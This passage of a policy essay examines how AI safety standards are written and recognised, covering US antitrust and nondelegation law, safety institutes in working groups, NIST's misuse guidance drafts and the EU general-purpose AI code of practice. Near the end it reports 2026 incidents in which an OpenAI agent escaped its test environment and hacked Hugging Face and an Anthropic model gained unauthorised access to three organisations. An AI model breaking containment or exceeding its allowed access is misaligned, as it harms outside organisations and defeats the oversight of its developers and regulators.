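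The steel companies had not broken the association's formal rules. They argued that their conduct amounted to lobbying governments, an activity US competition law generally protects. The Supreme Court disagreed because firms with a financial interest had used their votes in a private body to keep out a competing product. An AI developer may likewise be liable if it packs a consortium's meeting to exclude a rival's method, even though it can safely ask a legislature for a weak law. Packing a meeting is most dangerous when governments routinely adopt the resulting standard, so official recognition makes fair voting more important.

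The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 reduced the antitrust risk for standards bodies. It requires courts to judge their standards development under the rule of reason, and limits damages to actual losses if they notify the government in advance. But the Act doesn't protect the companies that take part in a standards body, and the body itself must have almost the same five qualities that Circular A-119 lists.

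A dispute over computer security tested that second condition. NSS Labs, which tested security products, accused their makers of using a joint body, AMTSO, to boycott testers that did not follow its standard. AMTSO relied on the 2004 act when it asked the court to dismiss the claim that this was illegal outright. According to Contreras (2019), the Justice Department intervened to argue that the court should not dismiss the claim yet, because whether AMTSO qualified as a standards body was a disputed question of fact. An AI consortium that excluded outsiders and then set terms for the people who test its members' models could face the same argument.

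A consortium could avoid much of this risk by opening its membership and adding an appeals process. The Defense Production Act could also help, because it lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives the participants a defence against competition claims. Thomas (2026) proposes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the president use the Act to create an early version of a self-regulatory organisation for AI. The organisation would write testing guidelines, CAISI would approve them, and federal agencies would buy only from developers that complied.

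The government made such an agreement in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The work must serve national defence, which the act defines broadly, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the same purpose. Developers would not have to join. The legal defence covers only what companies do to carry out the agreement, so it would not protect members that used safety meetings to divide up customers.

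### Why a private body cannot make law alone

In the US, the private nondelegation doctrine also bars the government from letting a private body make binding rules without government control. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a revised law that let industry boards propose prices but left the decision to a public commission.

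How much control officials need is still disputed. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the private authority that wrote safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission had to approve any rules consistent with the statute and could not change them itself. Congress quickly gave the commission that power, and another appeals court upheld the amended law the following year. Thomas notes that some courts have indicated that a supervisor must be able to edit the private body's rules as well as approve them. On that view, even the electricity arrangement could be vulnerable, because FERC can send a standard back but cannot rewrite it.

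An agency largely avoids the problem when it refers to a standard that already exists, because officials have read the text and chosen it. Partly for this reason, a federal regulation can incorporate only a specific edition, and later versions do not apply until the agency approves them. This protects the public if a committee quietly weakens its standard, but it also keeps old editions in force. OMB suggests that agencies review these references every three to five years, which is too slow for tests of frontier models.

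A duty to explain does not raise the same difficulty, because each developer decides which standards to put in its framework. This legal route has the fewest constitutional problems, but leaving the choice to developers also makes it one of the weakest.

### Why recognition may stop at the border

Each form of recognition comes from a particular legal system and usually has effect only there. A US agency could adopt a Forum standard if it was suitable and no consensus standard existed. In Europe, the same text would create a presumption of conformity only if a European standards body adopted it in response to a Commission request and the Commission published a reference to it.

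Even an international standard may not cover what a law requires. ISO and IEC already had a standard for managing AI within an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, but European committees wrote EN 18286 because they needed a text that matched the AI Act's requirements, which concern the safety and rights of people outside the company. A firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may have done much of the necessary work, but its certificate does not give it a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

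World trade rules reduce these differences but do not remove them. Members of the World Trade Organization must base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. They must also give "positive consideration" to accepting other countries' regulations as equivalent, though they need not accept them. These rules cover goods, not services, so they may not help a developer that sells access to its model over the internet.

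Laws also differ in what they regulate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that countries, and even US states, disagree on key definitions and scope. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would face the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but fall outside California's SB 53. A consortium standard based on California's definition would not cover that model, so its developer could not use the standard to show European regulators that it complies.

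Google has proposed that countries test their own firms' models and accept one another's approvals, according to Thomas. A developer would then need to satisfy only one regulator, which would make following a recognised standard much more valuable but also give the developer a reason to prefer the most lenient country. Regulators would therefore have to trust one another's tests and the independence of the people who wrote them. The American testing centre has instructions to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of US technology, which could make it harder for other regulators to trust its tests.

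## AI safety institutes in standards working groups

Firms in a working group, like regulators abroad, have to decide whether to trust an AI safety institute, because the institute's officials can seldom compel the firms to do anything. Giving the officials a vote would add little, since a public member's veto usually just leaves the group without a standard, so they have to influence the text in other ways.

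### How officials could help or harm a standard

Suppose a draft rule requires 30 days of testing, and one firm in the working group wants to cut this to two weeks. An institute that has tested several developers' models might be able to show, without naming the developers, that testers found the worst problems in the third week.

An institute can also raise a subject that members would rather keep off the agenda, by writing a first draft or funding research on a test that does not yet exist. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), which Fort co-wrote, argues that institutes' expertise and funding help standards bodies produce better standards faster. The claim about speed seems less certain, because disagreements over the subjects an institute raises may slow the work.

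Safety institute officials may speak for people who will never attend a working group meeting, but their government decides whom they represent. When Britain renamed its safety institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it explicitly dropped societal issues such as bias and the spread of disinformation from the institute's work (Fortune, 2025). Since then, the institute has been more likely to advocate for a hospital worried about cyber-attacks than for a person refused a loan by a biased model.

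Finally, firms may take an official's presence as a sign of what the government will later reward or require. In the three-firm example, a firm complied if it put the chance of official recognition above 40 percent. If an official's regular attendance raised the firm's estimate from 30 to 45 percent, the firm would comply even though the text had not changed. But an institute usually cannot grant recognition itself, so the signal may be false, and firms that spent money because of a false signal would probably ignore the next one.

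An institute official's attendance can make a weak standard look better than it is. If the group deletes the duty to withhold a dangerous model and the official stays, firms can still advertise the government's involvement, and legislators may see less need for a law. Objecting is also risky, because the British and American institutes both need developers' permission to test their models. An annoyed developer could legally provide its next model late or with less access. The official would know this before objecting, but a legal right of access would remove the threat.

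### Fort's case for institutes as standard-setters

In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort argues that institutes suit this work because they combine technical expertise with government status, already cooperate internationally, and can bring together their countries' AI firms and researchers. Fort judges standard-setting by three criteria:

- **Responsiveness** means that the process keeps pace with AI and revises standards when the technology changes.
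- **Legitimacy** means that people trust the result, which requires a broad range of participants, protection against capture, and endorsement by the relevant countries.
- **Expertise** means that the participants know enough to write feasible, specific standards, so that somebody can check compliance objectively.

The criteria can conflict, since every additional participant may bring legitimacy but also takes up time. Fort rates three groupings of countries against them.

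| Grouping | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | An example of what it could write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (ten countries, most of them rich US allies, and the EU) | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Members of the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work internally |

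In the first grouping, institutes would write standards themselves and could later submit them to ISO and IEC, but China and other excluded countries might reject them. In the second, officials would probably negotiate behind closed doors, mostly without industry, civil society or poorer countries, but Fort expects standards backed by the largest AI powers to spread anyway. In the third, institutes would only advise the national bodies that hold the votes. Fort recommends using all three groupings, with the institutes keeping them consistent.

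The ratings are Fort's own judgements, and some are more extreme than the reasoning behind them. For example, Fort writes that the first grouping's exclusivity "might slightly decrease its legitimacy", but rates its legitimacy as low. The interpretability example is also premature because, as Fort notes, NIST thinks the subject needs more basic science first.

Later events have weakened several of Fort's assumptions. Fort expected the Seoul signatories to agree on thresholds fairly easily because they shared values and were politically aligned, and suggested that preparations for the Paris summit in February 2025 might produce the political backing needed for talks with China. At that summit, the US vice president, JD Vance, called for less regulation, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the declaration. The American centre now has instructions to oppose burdensome foreign regulation,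 which could include the laws of other Seoul signatories.

Fort also wrote that most institutes, especially Britain's, would need broader mandates before they could set standards. Instead, Britain narrowed its institute's focus, and the United States gave its institute a commercial mission. That mission undermines Fort's remedy for capture in the ISO system, which relies on institutes to represent the public interest when they advise national bodies. Fort's doubts about the speed of formal standards bodies have held up better, since Europe's AI standards are late.

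### The US consortium before and after 2025

The US AI Safety Institute Consortium was the largest attempt to put an institute and AI firms in the same working groups. In November 2023, NIST invited organisations to join and gave them 75 days to apply. More than 600 sent letters of interest, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, and over 200 had become members by February 2024. Applicants had to offer useful expertise, products, data or models. Because NIST chose among the applicants, the leading developers could not keep out their critics, which they can do at the Frontier Model Forum.

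Members worked on five subjects: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content (such as fake images), evaluations, red-teaming, and the safety and security of models. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In December 2024 the members, by then more than 290, met in person for the first time. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* lists three main pieces of work that they presented:

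- a template that organisations could use to report voluntarily how they manage the risks of generative AI
- ways to improve tests of whether models could help somebody misuse chemistry or biology
- an assessment of the difficulties in protecting models against deliberate misuse

All three could help somebody write a standard, but none was a minimum standard that a developer could meet or fail.

Outsiders can't tell how much NIST's officials contributed to this work. NIST promised in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) that the work would be "open and transparent". But FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* (2026) that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST's account of the December meeting is a partial exception, but outsiders would need drafts and minutes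 to see who changed what.

The consortium's agenda changed soon after the change of government. According to a WIRED article reprinted by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, NIST sent members a new agreement in March 2025 that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of them. NIST also asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias", and dropped the development of tools for labelling synthetic content, which had been one of the five subjects. Because NIST wrote the agreements, a new administration could redirect the work of nearly 300 organisations by revising them.

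NIST's safety institute became CAISI that June, and little news of the consortium appeared until NIST renamed it in May 2026. NIST announced six task groups:

| Task group | Work |
|---|---|
| Zero drafts | Preliminary standards for testing AI systems |
| Evaluation methods | Gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation |
| Documentation | Templates for describing data, models, systems and tests |
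| Annotation | Tools for NIST's programme on AI's risks and effects |
| Limitations of generative AI | Misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, with a US intelligence research agency |
| Chemical and biological security | Methods of testing for these dangers |

NIST described only the last of these as a group restarting from the old consortium. That group returned while work on fairness disappeared from the agreement, which suggests that national security subjects survive a change of government better than social ones.

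NIST expected work to resume in earnest in August 2026. In its guidance for members, it now asks them to submit opinion articles for clearance before publishing them. A member that thought officials had accepted a weak text would therefore find it harder to warn the public.

### Standards for AI agents

In February 2026 CAISI launched an initiative on AI agents, systems that can work with little supervision on tasks such as writing software or managing email. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides the work into three parts. First, CAISI will help industry develop standards and support American leadership in international standards bodies. Second, it will encourage open-source protocols (shared technical rules that anyone can use). Third, it will advance research on agents' security and identity.

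CAISI began by asking for information on security, while another part of NIST sought comments on how to identify agents and control what they may do. CAISI also planned meetings, starting in April, on barriers to AI use in particular industries. In this arrangement, the public body chooses the subjects and collects evidence, but industry takes the lead in writing the standards.

This could work well where firms themselves want a standard. An agent that can't work with other companies' software is less useful, so developers may prefer a rival's protocol to none, as modem makers did. Some of these standards could also reduce risk. For instance, if agents had reliable identities, investigators could more easily trace one that had damaged a computer system.

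In its announcement, CAISI presents security mainly as a way to make agents trustworthy for their users and encourage people to adopt them. An agent could serve its user securely while harming a stranger. If CAISI doesn't raise that problem in a working group, the firms in it may have little reason to.

Fort thought that standards for connecting systems needed the broadest international participation. CAISI wants agents to work together across borders, but its stated aims also include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Other countries may be wary of protocols tied to that aim, even well-engineered ones.

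### What the international network agreed

Britain's institute plays its clearest role in standards by coordinating an international network of institutes and similar bodies. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, after members had carried out a joint testing exercise, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch. A year later it took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and shifted its focus to how to test AI.

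Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, in late 2025. They then published a list of agreed practices for automated evaluations and a list of open questions (NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*). Separating the two was sensible, because committees often hide disagreements in vague wording that everybody can accept. After another meeting, in Seoul, the network produced fuller guidance, *Best Practice* (2026).

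An automated evaluation gives a model a repeatable set of tasks and scores each answer without direct human judgement. Another language model often does the scoring, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains. This makes large tests practical but adds a source of error. Suppose 2 percent of a model's answers are dangerous, and the scoring model misjudges 5 percent of dangerous answers and 5 percent of harmless ones. It would label 6.8 percent of all answers dangerous (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05), more than three times the true figure. Two institutes with different scoring models could reach different conclusions from identical answers, so they need common methods before they can rely on each other's results.

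Members have also written separately about related problems. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian contribution to the network's series, recommends providing enough information for readers to understand a result, trust it and use it responsibly. Deciding how much is enough will be hard, because a published test question can end up in the next model's training data and stop being a useful test.

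The network's progress partly supports Fort's high rating for responsiveness. The network produced detailed guidance 20 months after its launch, while Europe's standards bodies took 41 months from the Commission's request to produce their first harmonised AI standard. The comparison overstates the network's responsiveness, though, because its guidance covers a narrower subject and has no legal force.

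The guidance explains how to test models and is for people who evaluate them on behalf of governments and businesses. Fort had hoped that a similar group of countries could also agree on safety thresholds. A minimum standard would need both test methods and thresholds, because a developer could measure a model perfectly and still not know which result should stop a release.

### What changed between two drafts of NIST's guidance

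Outsiders can follow an institute's drafting most closely in NIST's guidance on the misuse of AI models. The US AI Safety Institute wrote the text and firms commented on it, the reverse of their roles in a consortium. The drafts therefore show how much of an institute's proposals remains after comments, but not what an official adds to an industry text.

The institute published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST, 2024) in July 2024. The voluntary guidance set out seven objectives, from anticipating how people might misuse a model to disclosing how the developer manages the risk. More than 70 experts commented, and the institute released a second draft (NIST, 2025) on 15 January 2025.

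| Subject | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with other tools | Estimate how much more a model would help an attacker than existing tools do | The same, but the draft now names this "marginal risk" and applies throughout to the risk a model adds |
| Limits on risk | Define a risk threshold for each type of threat | Match each expected capability with suitable safeguards |
| Red teams | Rely on outside experts who are "meaningfully independent" | Treat independence as one factor when choosing the team |
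| Unsafe releases | Modify, delay or cancel them | Modify or delay them |
| Sharing risk practices | Give information to independent people who can expose failings | Share it with other developers and firms in the supply chain, as appropriate |
| Formal handling of concerns | For employees and contractors | For the public as well |

The change on marginal risk closely matches an industry request. The Frontier Model Forum (2024) noted that the first draft called for comparisons without explicitly describing this as a marginal risk approach, and asked the institute to clarify whether it was one. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists greater emphasis on marginal risk among the second draft's main improvements.

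The match doesn't prove that the Forum caused the change. The Forum noted in its letter that another US agency had already defined marginal risk explicitly in a report on open models, and other commenters may have made the same request. But the change suited the Forum's members, and it allows the "risk creep" that the Forum described a few months later.

The Forum's influence on disclosure is harder to judge. The Forum argued that publishing the details of tests could help attackers and spoil the tests, and suggested publishing some test questions while keeping others secret. The second draft answers the Forum's concern with new advice to limit what developers share when details are sensitive, for instance by giving them only to national security authorities.

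But the institute also removed the advice to give information to independent people with the power to expose failings. The Forum had not requested this in its letter, and it was not needed to protect secrets, because an independent reviewer could read sensitive details in confidence and tell the public only that a developer had neglected its tests. The second draft still lists accountability as a purpose of disclosure, but it no longer gives developers specific advice on how to provide it.

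The Forum didn't ask for weaker language on red teams either. It asked what kind of expertise counted, and recommended biologists with laboratory experience for biological threats. It also didn't ask the institute in its letter to drop risk thresholds or the option of cancelling a release. Somebody else may have asked for those cuts, or the institute's staff may have changed their minds. SIIA, a software trade association, says in a summary of its comments that it asked the institute to label practices "aspirational" where the institute could not offer technical guidance. According to a footnote in the second draft, developers may be unable to achieve some objectives fully with current science.

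The institute softened its own text under the government that had created it. The second draft came out five days before the Trump administration took office, so the new administration did not order these changes, though officials may have anticipated its views.

Civil society groups and supporters of open models also got some of what they wanted:

- The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, asked for guidance covering everyone who handles a model, not only its developer. The second draft has a new section on eight such groups, including cloud companies and app stores. The AI Alliance says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations.
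- The think tank IAPS, in its comments on the first draft, proposed arranging the objectives in the order in which developers build and release a model. The institute kept its seven objectives but added a diagram that places them in that sequence.
- The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a way to report misuse after release. The first draft already covered incident reports, but the second also advises developers to share them with one another.
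- The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched its earlier advice, including more detail on timelines.

MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) noted the need for later guidance on accidents and on AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The second draft of the guidance still leaves out accidental harm.

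The second draft of NIST's misuse guidance adds appendices on measurement methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber-attacks, so it teaches developers much more about how to run a test. But it gives less definite advice about who should do the testing and which results should stop a release. An institute's technical knowledge may therefore survive a round of comments more easily than its proposals for restraining developers, though two drafts of one document can't establish a general rule. The guidance was still a draft in August 2025, according to a later update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024).

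### How to isolate an institute's effect

None of this evidence isolates the effect of an institute's participation. Fort's ratings are predictions, the US consortium has not published its minutes, and nobody knows what NIST's guidance would have looked like if an industry group had written it alone.

An experiment could give better evidence of how safety institute officials affect standards. A consortium with many working groups could randomly choose half of them and assign an official from a safety institute to each. Every group would publish its first and final drafts. Readers who did not know which groups had an official would then count the testable requirements in each draft and record who had to check compliance and what happened after a failure. Without random assignment, institutes would send their staff to the most important or most contentious groups, whose texts might differ anyway.

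The experiment would need more groups than NIST's consortium has. Suppose the number of testable requirements typically varies by about 4 between groups, and an official's presence raises it by 3. With three groups on each side, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.3, so chance could easily hide the effect. With 30 groups on each side, the standard error would fall to about 1, and researchers would probably detect the difference.

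A cheaper study would randomize clauses instead of working groups. If a committee had 60 disputed clauses, the institute could submit its test results on 30 of them, chosen at random, and researchers could compare how the two sets changed. This would measure the effect of the institute's evidence but not of its official's presence, since the official would be there throughout. It could also understate the effect of the evidence, because members persuaded by test results on one clause might apply what they learned to clauses in the other set.

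Either version would measure only the text of the standard. Researchers would have to follow the developers for several years to learn whether they adopted the stricter clauses and kept to them. A group with an official might write a better standard that fewer firms would sign.

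## The European code of practice as drafting run by a regulator

No consortium has run such an experiment, but the European Union has tried giving officials a much larger role than attending meetings. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, convened working groups for a code of practice on general-purpose AI. Independent experts wrote the text, and the companies that would have to follow it could comment but had no vote.

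The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms from the most powerful capabilities), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It gives little detail on how. The code supplies that detail in its chapter on safety and security. Its other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for a wider group of developers.

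### Who wrote the code

The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024. The European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants from companies, universities, civil society groups, rights holders and national governments, along with over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

The Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess systemic risks, how to reduce them by technical means, and how companies should organize themselves to manage them. Nine of the experts are credited on the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), including Yoshua Bengio, a well-known AI researcher, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

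| Stage | Date | What the experts had to work from |
|---|---|---|
| Opening meeting | September 2024 | Almost 430 submissions to a public consultation |
| First draft | November 2024 | The consultation and a workshop with model developers |
| Second draft | December 2024 | 354 comments, working group meetings and more developer workshops |
| Third draft | March 2025 | 336 further submissions |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Comments on the third draft and more meetings |

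At the opening meeting, the European Commission expected a final text in April 2025. The code came out ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May, and only 23 days before developers' legal duties began.

The experts did not need every participant's consent, so one reluctant developer could not block a strict text the way the lenient firm could in the bargaining example. The developers still had some leverage because they could refuse to sign. The experts therefore had to write a code that the leading companies would adopt and that was strict enough for the Commission and a board of national governments to accept as adequate.

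### What became stricter, looser or clearer

The rules on reporting incidents became much clearer. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set no fixed number of days. The final version allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people's health. Anyone who knows the dates of an incident and its report can tell whether a firm complied.

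The list of risks that every developer must assess became shorter. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider, and the final chapter names only four compulsory ones:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation

The final chapter partly makes up for this by requiring companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But a company can more easily conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk. The agenda of NIST's consortium narrowed in a similar way, although a new government ordered that change.

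The final chapter still requires independent evaluators to test a model, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed an assessment or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is sensible while good evaluators are scarce, but a developer that doesn't want outside testing may not search very hard, so the AI Office would have to check the search.

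The experts also dropped the numerical performance indicators that the second draft had attached to many of its measures. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that it "sharpened the reporting commitments" instead, and that readers should not expect indicators in the final version. This gave the AI Office fuller reports but removed figures that might have made companies easier to compare.

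The final chapter lets each company decide how much risk is too much. A signatory sets its own risk tiers, justifies them to the AI Office, and may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The code therefore provides a consequence and an outside check, but it does not set the common threshold that a minimum standard would need.

The code's requirements can still become stricter without a new draft, and an industry consortium could influence them. Developers must often use "state of the art" methods, which the chapter defines as going beyond best practice. It defines best practice partly by what developers of the most advanced models accept. If the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed on a good way to rate jailbreaks, the AI Office could treat that as best practice and expect signatories to do at least as well.

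The final version contains 40 measures across three chapters, according to a European Parliament briefing (EPRS, 2025). Some still needed explaining long after publication. Under Commitment 8, companies assign responsibility for managing risk. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out how to interpret this commitment, with a checklist for four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works.

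### Complaints about access and burden

Model developers could attend the working groups like everyone else, but they also had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs in every drafting round. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process through interviews and lobbying papers. According to Euronews (2025), they concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. The European Writers' Council supported them and called the procedure flawed in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

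*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the same two groups also prepared a complaint to the EU's ombudswoman, alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest.

The European Commission defended the separate workshops by saying that the code was mainly addressed to developers, and it promised to share minutes with all participants. When the third draft came out, the Commission announced that the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations and companies that build on other firms' models to further discussions.

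Developers had better access. If 1,000 participants divided evenly among the four groups, a two-hour meeting would give each person less than 30 seconds to speak, while a workshop for a few dozen companies allows a real conversation. Outsiders can read the minutes of a workshop, but they can't respond to an argument until the chairs have already heard it.

It is much harder to show that this access weakened the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach", and the third draft was looser in at least two respects. That sequence fits the campaigners' account, but the chairs also received hundreds of other comments. They also kept outside evaluation in the code, although it takes up developers' time and exposes their models to outsiders.

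Companies complained about the burden and about the code's legal reach. Google said it would sign but warned that the regulation could stifle innovation, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025). The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. The Commission answered that the code is voluntary and adds nothing to the Act's obligations.

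That answer is legally correct but understates the code's practical force. A company may choose another method, but it must then persuade the AI Office that its method is good enough, and the code is the obvious point of comparison.

### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

The Commission announced 26 initial signatories in August 2025, as Kroet (2025) reported. The list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later had 21 full signatories:

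| Position | Leading developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

Five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed a text that none of them controlled. According to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The code was legitimate enough for the European regulator to rely on, but the US objection leaves its recognition abroad far from certain.

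Signing the code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies, although it brings no presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the AI Office will focus on whether signatories follow the code. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

A company that does not sign the code has to report what measures it takes instead and explain why they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with those in the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta, which rejected the code, may therefore have to compare its practices with it. xAI has to prove compliance by other means only on transparency and copyright.

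Refusal could also matter in American courts. A Tech Policy Press article argues that a US company's failure to implement the code could count as a lack of reasonable care. The argument resembles the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, but a court would not have to accept a voluntary European code as the standard of care for an American developer.

The law provides most of the financial pressure. A fine can reach 3 percent of a company's annual worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. Even a 1 percent chance of that fine would be an expected loss of $15 million, well above the $6 million at which compliance became worthwhile in the three-firm example.

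Signatories can withdraw at any time and can decide whether to sign a revised version. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years. Leading companies that dislike a stricter revision could threaten not to sign it, which gives them some of the bargaining power they lacked during the first drafting.

The code's signatories meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs, which makes it close to a consortium led by a regulator. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the fourth meeting, in July 2026, discussed how information about how people actually use models could improve risk assessments. The taskforce could help companies apply vague provisions consistently, but critics of the provider workshops may have similar worries about it. A decision about what a measure means can matter as much as its wording, and the people who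 commented on the drafts do not have seats.

### What enforcement has shown so far

The AI Office spent the first year talking to developers about how they assessed and reduced risks. It treated signatories that had not yet implemented the whole code as acting in good faith. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information and access to models, require firms to reduce risks, fine them, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The European Commission still calls technical conversations with developers its "first tool of choice".

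The AI Office unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about a third of the number of technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute. But the Office can demand access that the British institute has to request. A regulation that came into force on 10 August sets out how developers must provide that access and how the Commission can appoint independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

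The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both developers had signed the code, so signing it evidently did not guarantee adequate containment. OpenAI had also published an account of how its practices aligned with the code, which *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) described on 31 July, the same month OpenAI disclosed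 the breach.

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes press reports that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. INPO had a similar problem when Philadelphia Electric refused to hand over its investigation files, but it could only argue because it had no legal power like the AI Office's.

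The questions covered every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the breakout had affected the EU, and what the company had changed since. A panel of independent scientists, appointed in June 2026, helped write them, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The scientists' technical questions reach the companies through a regulator that can penalize a false or incomplete answer, which a safety institute in an industry working group usually cannot arrange.

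By early December nobody had paid a fine, but unnamed people quoted by Bloomberg said the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports the Commission's public position that it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

The companies may have a good defence. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers testing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the breaches could still count as failures of risk assessment. The code's safety chapter covers a model's whole life, including its development, but the code cannot extend the Act. If the lawyers are right, a signatory that contained its models badly during a test might breach the code but not the Act.

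### How it compares with drafting by companies

The code took a little over 11 months from the first invitation to publication. The Frontier Model Forum works at a similar pace, but its briefs mostly describe what members already do, which is easier to agree on. The code is also more specific than the briefs, and people outside the industry could read and criticise each draft before the experts finished the code. The Forum invited public comments on its jailbreak framework only after publishing version 1.0.

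Adoption of the code is high among leading Western developers and low among Chinese ones. The Act still applies to companies that refuse to sign if they offer their models in Europe, whereas a consortium has no authority over companies that haven't joined.

A law with deadlines and fines backed the code from the start, so these results may not be due to the AI Office's control of the drafting. Comparing the code with three other texts helps only a little in separating the two influences.

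| | With a law behind the text | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| A public body ran the drafting | The EU code, finished in 11 months | NIST's guidance on misuse, still a draft 13 months after its first version |
| A private body ran the drafting | Harmonised AI standards, the first finished after 41 months | The Frontier Model Forum's briefs, quick to appear but without testable requirements |

The left-hand column suggests that public control made drafting faster, and the top row suggests that the law helped get the text finished. But each cell has only one example, and the examples differ in other ways. The standards bodies had to get national delegations to agree on a much wider range of products, and NIST came under a new government while its guidance was still a draft.

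The law also affected what companies would accept. If the code had not been ready by August 2025, or had been inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself. As in the bargaining example, that threat might have led developers to write a fairly strict code on their own, and the AI Office's experts might have achieved little if the Commission had lacked that power. If another government copied the European procedure without a law behind it, a developer could refuse to sign and would not have to explain what it was doing instead.

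## The frontier AI standards authority proposed in 2026

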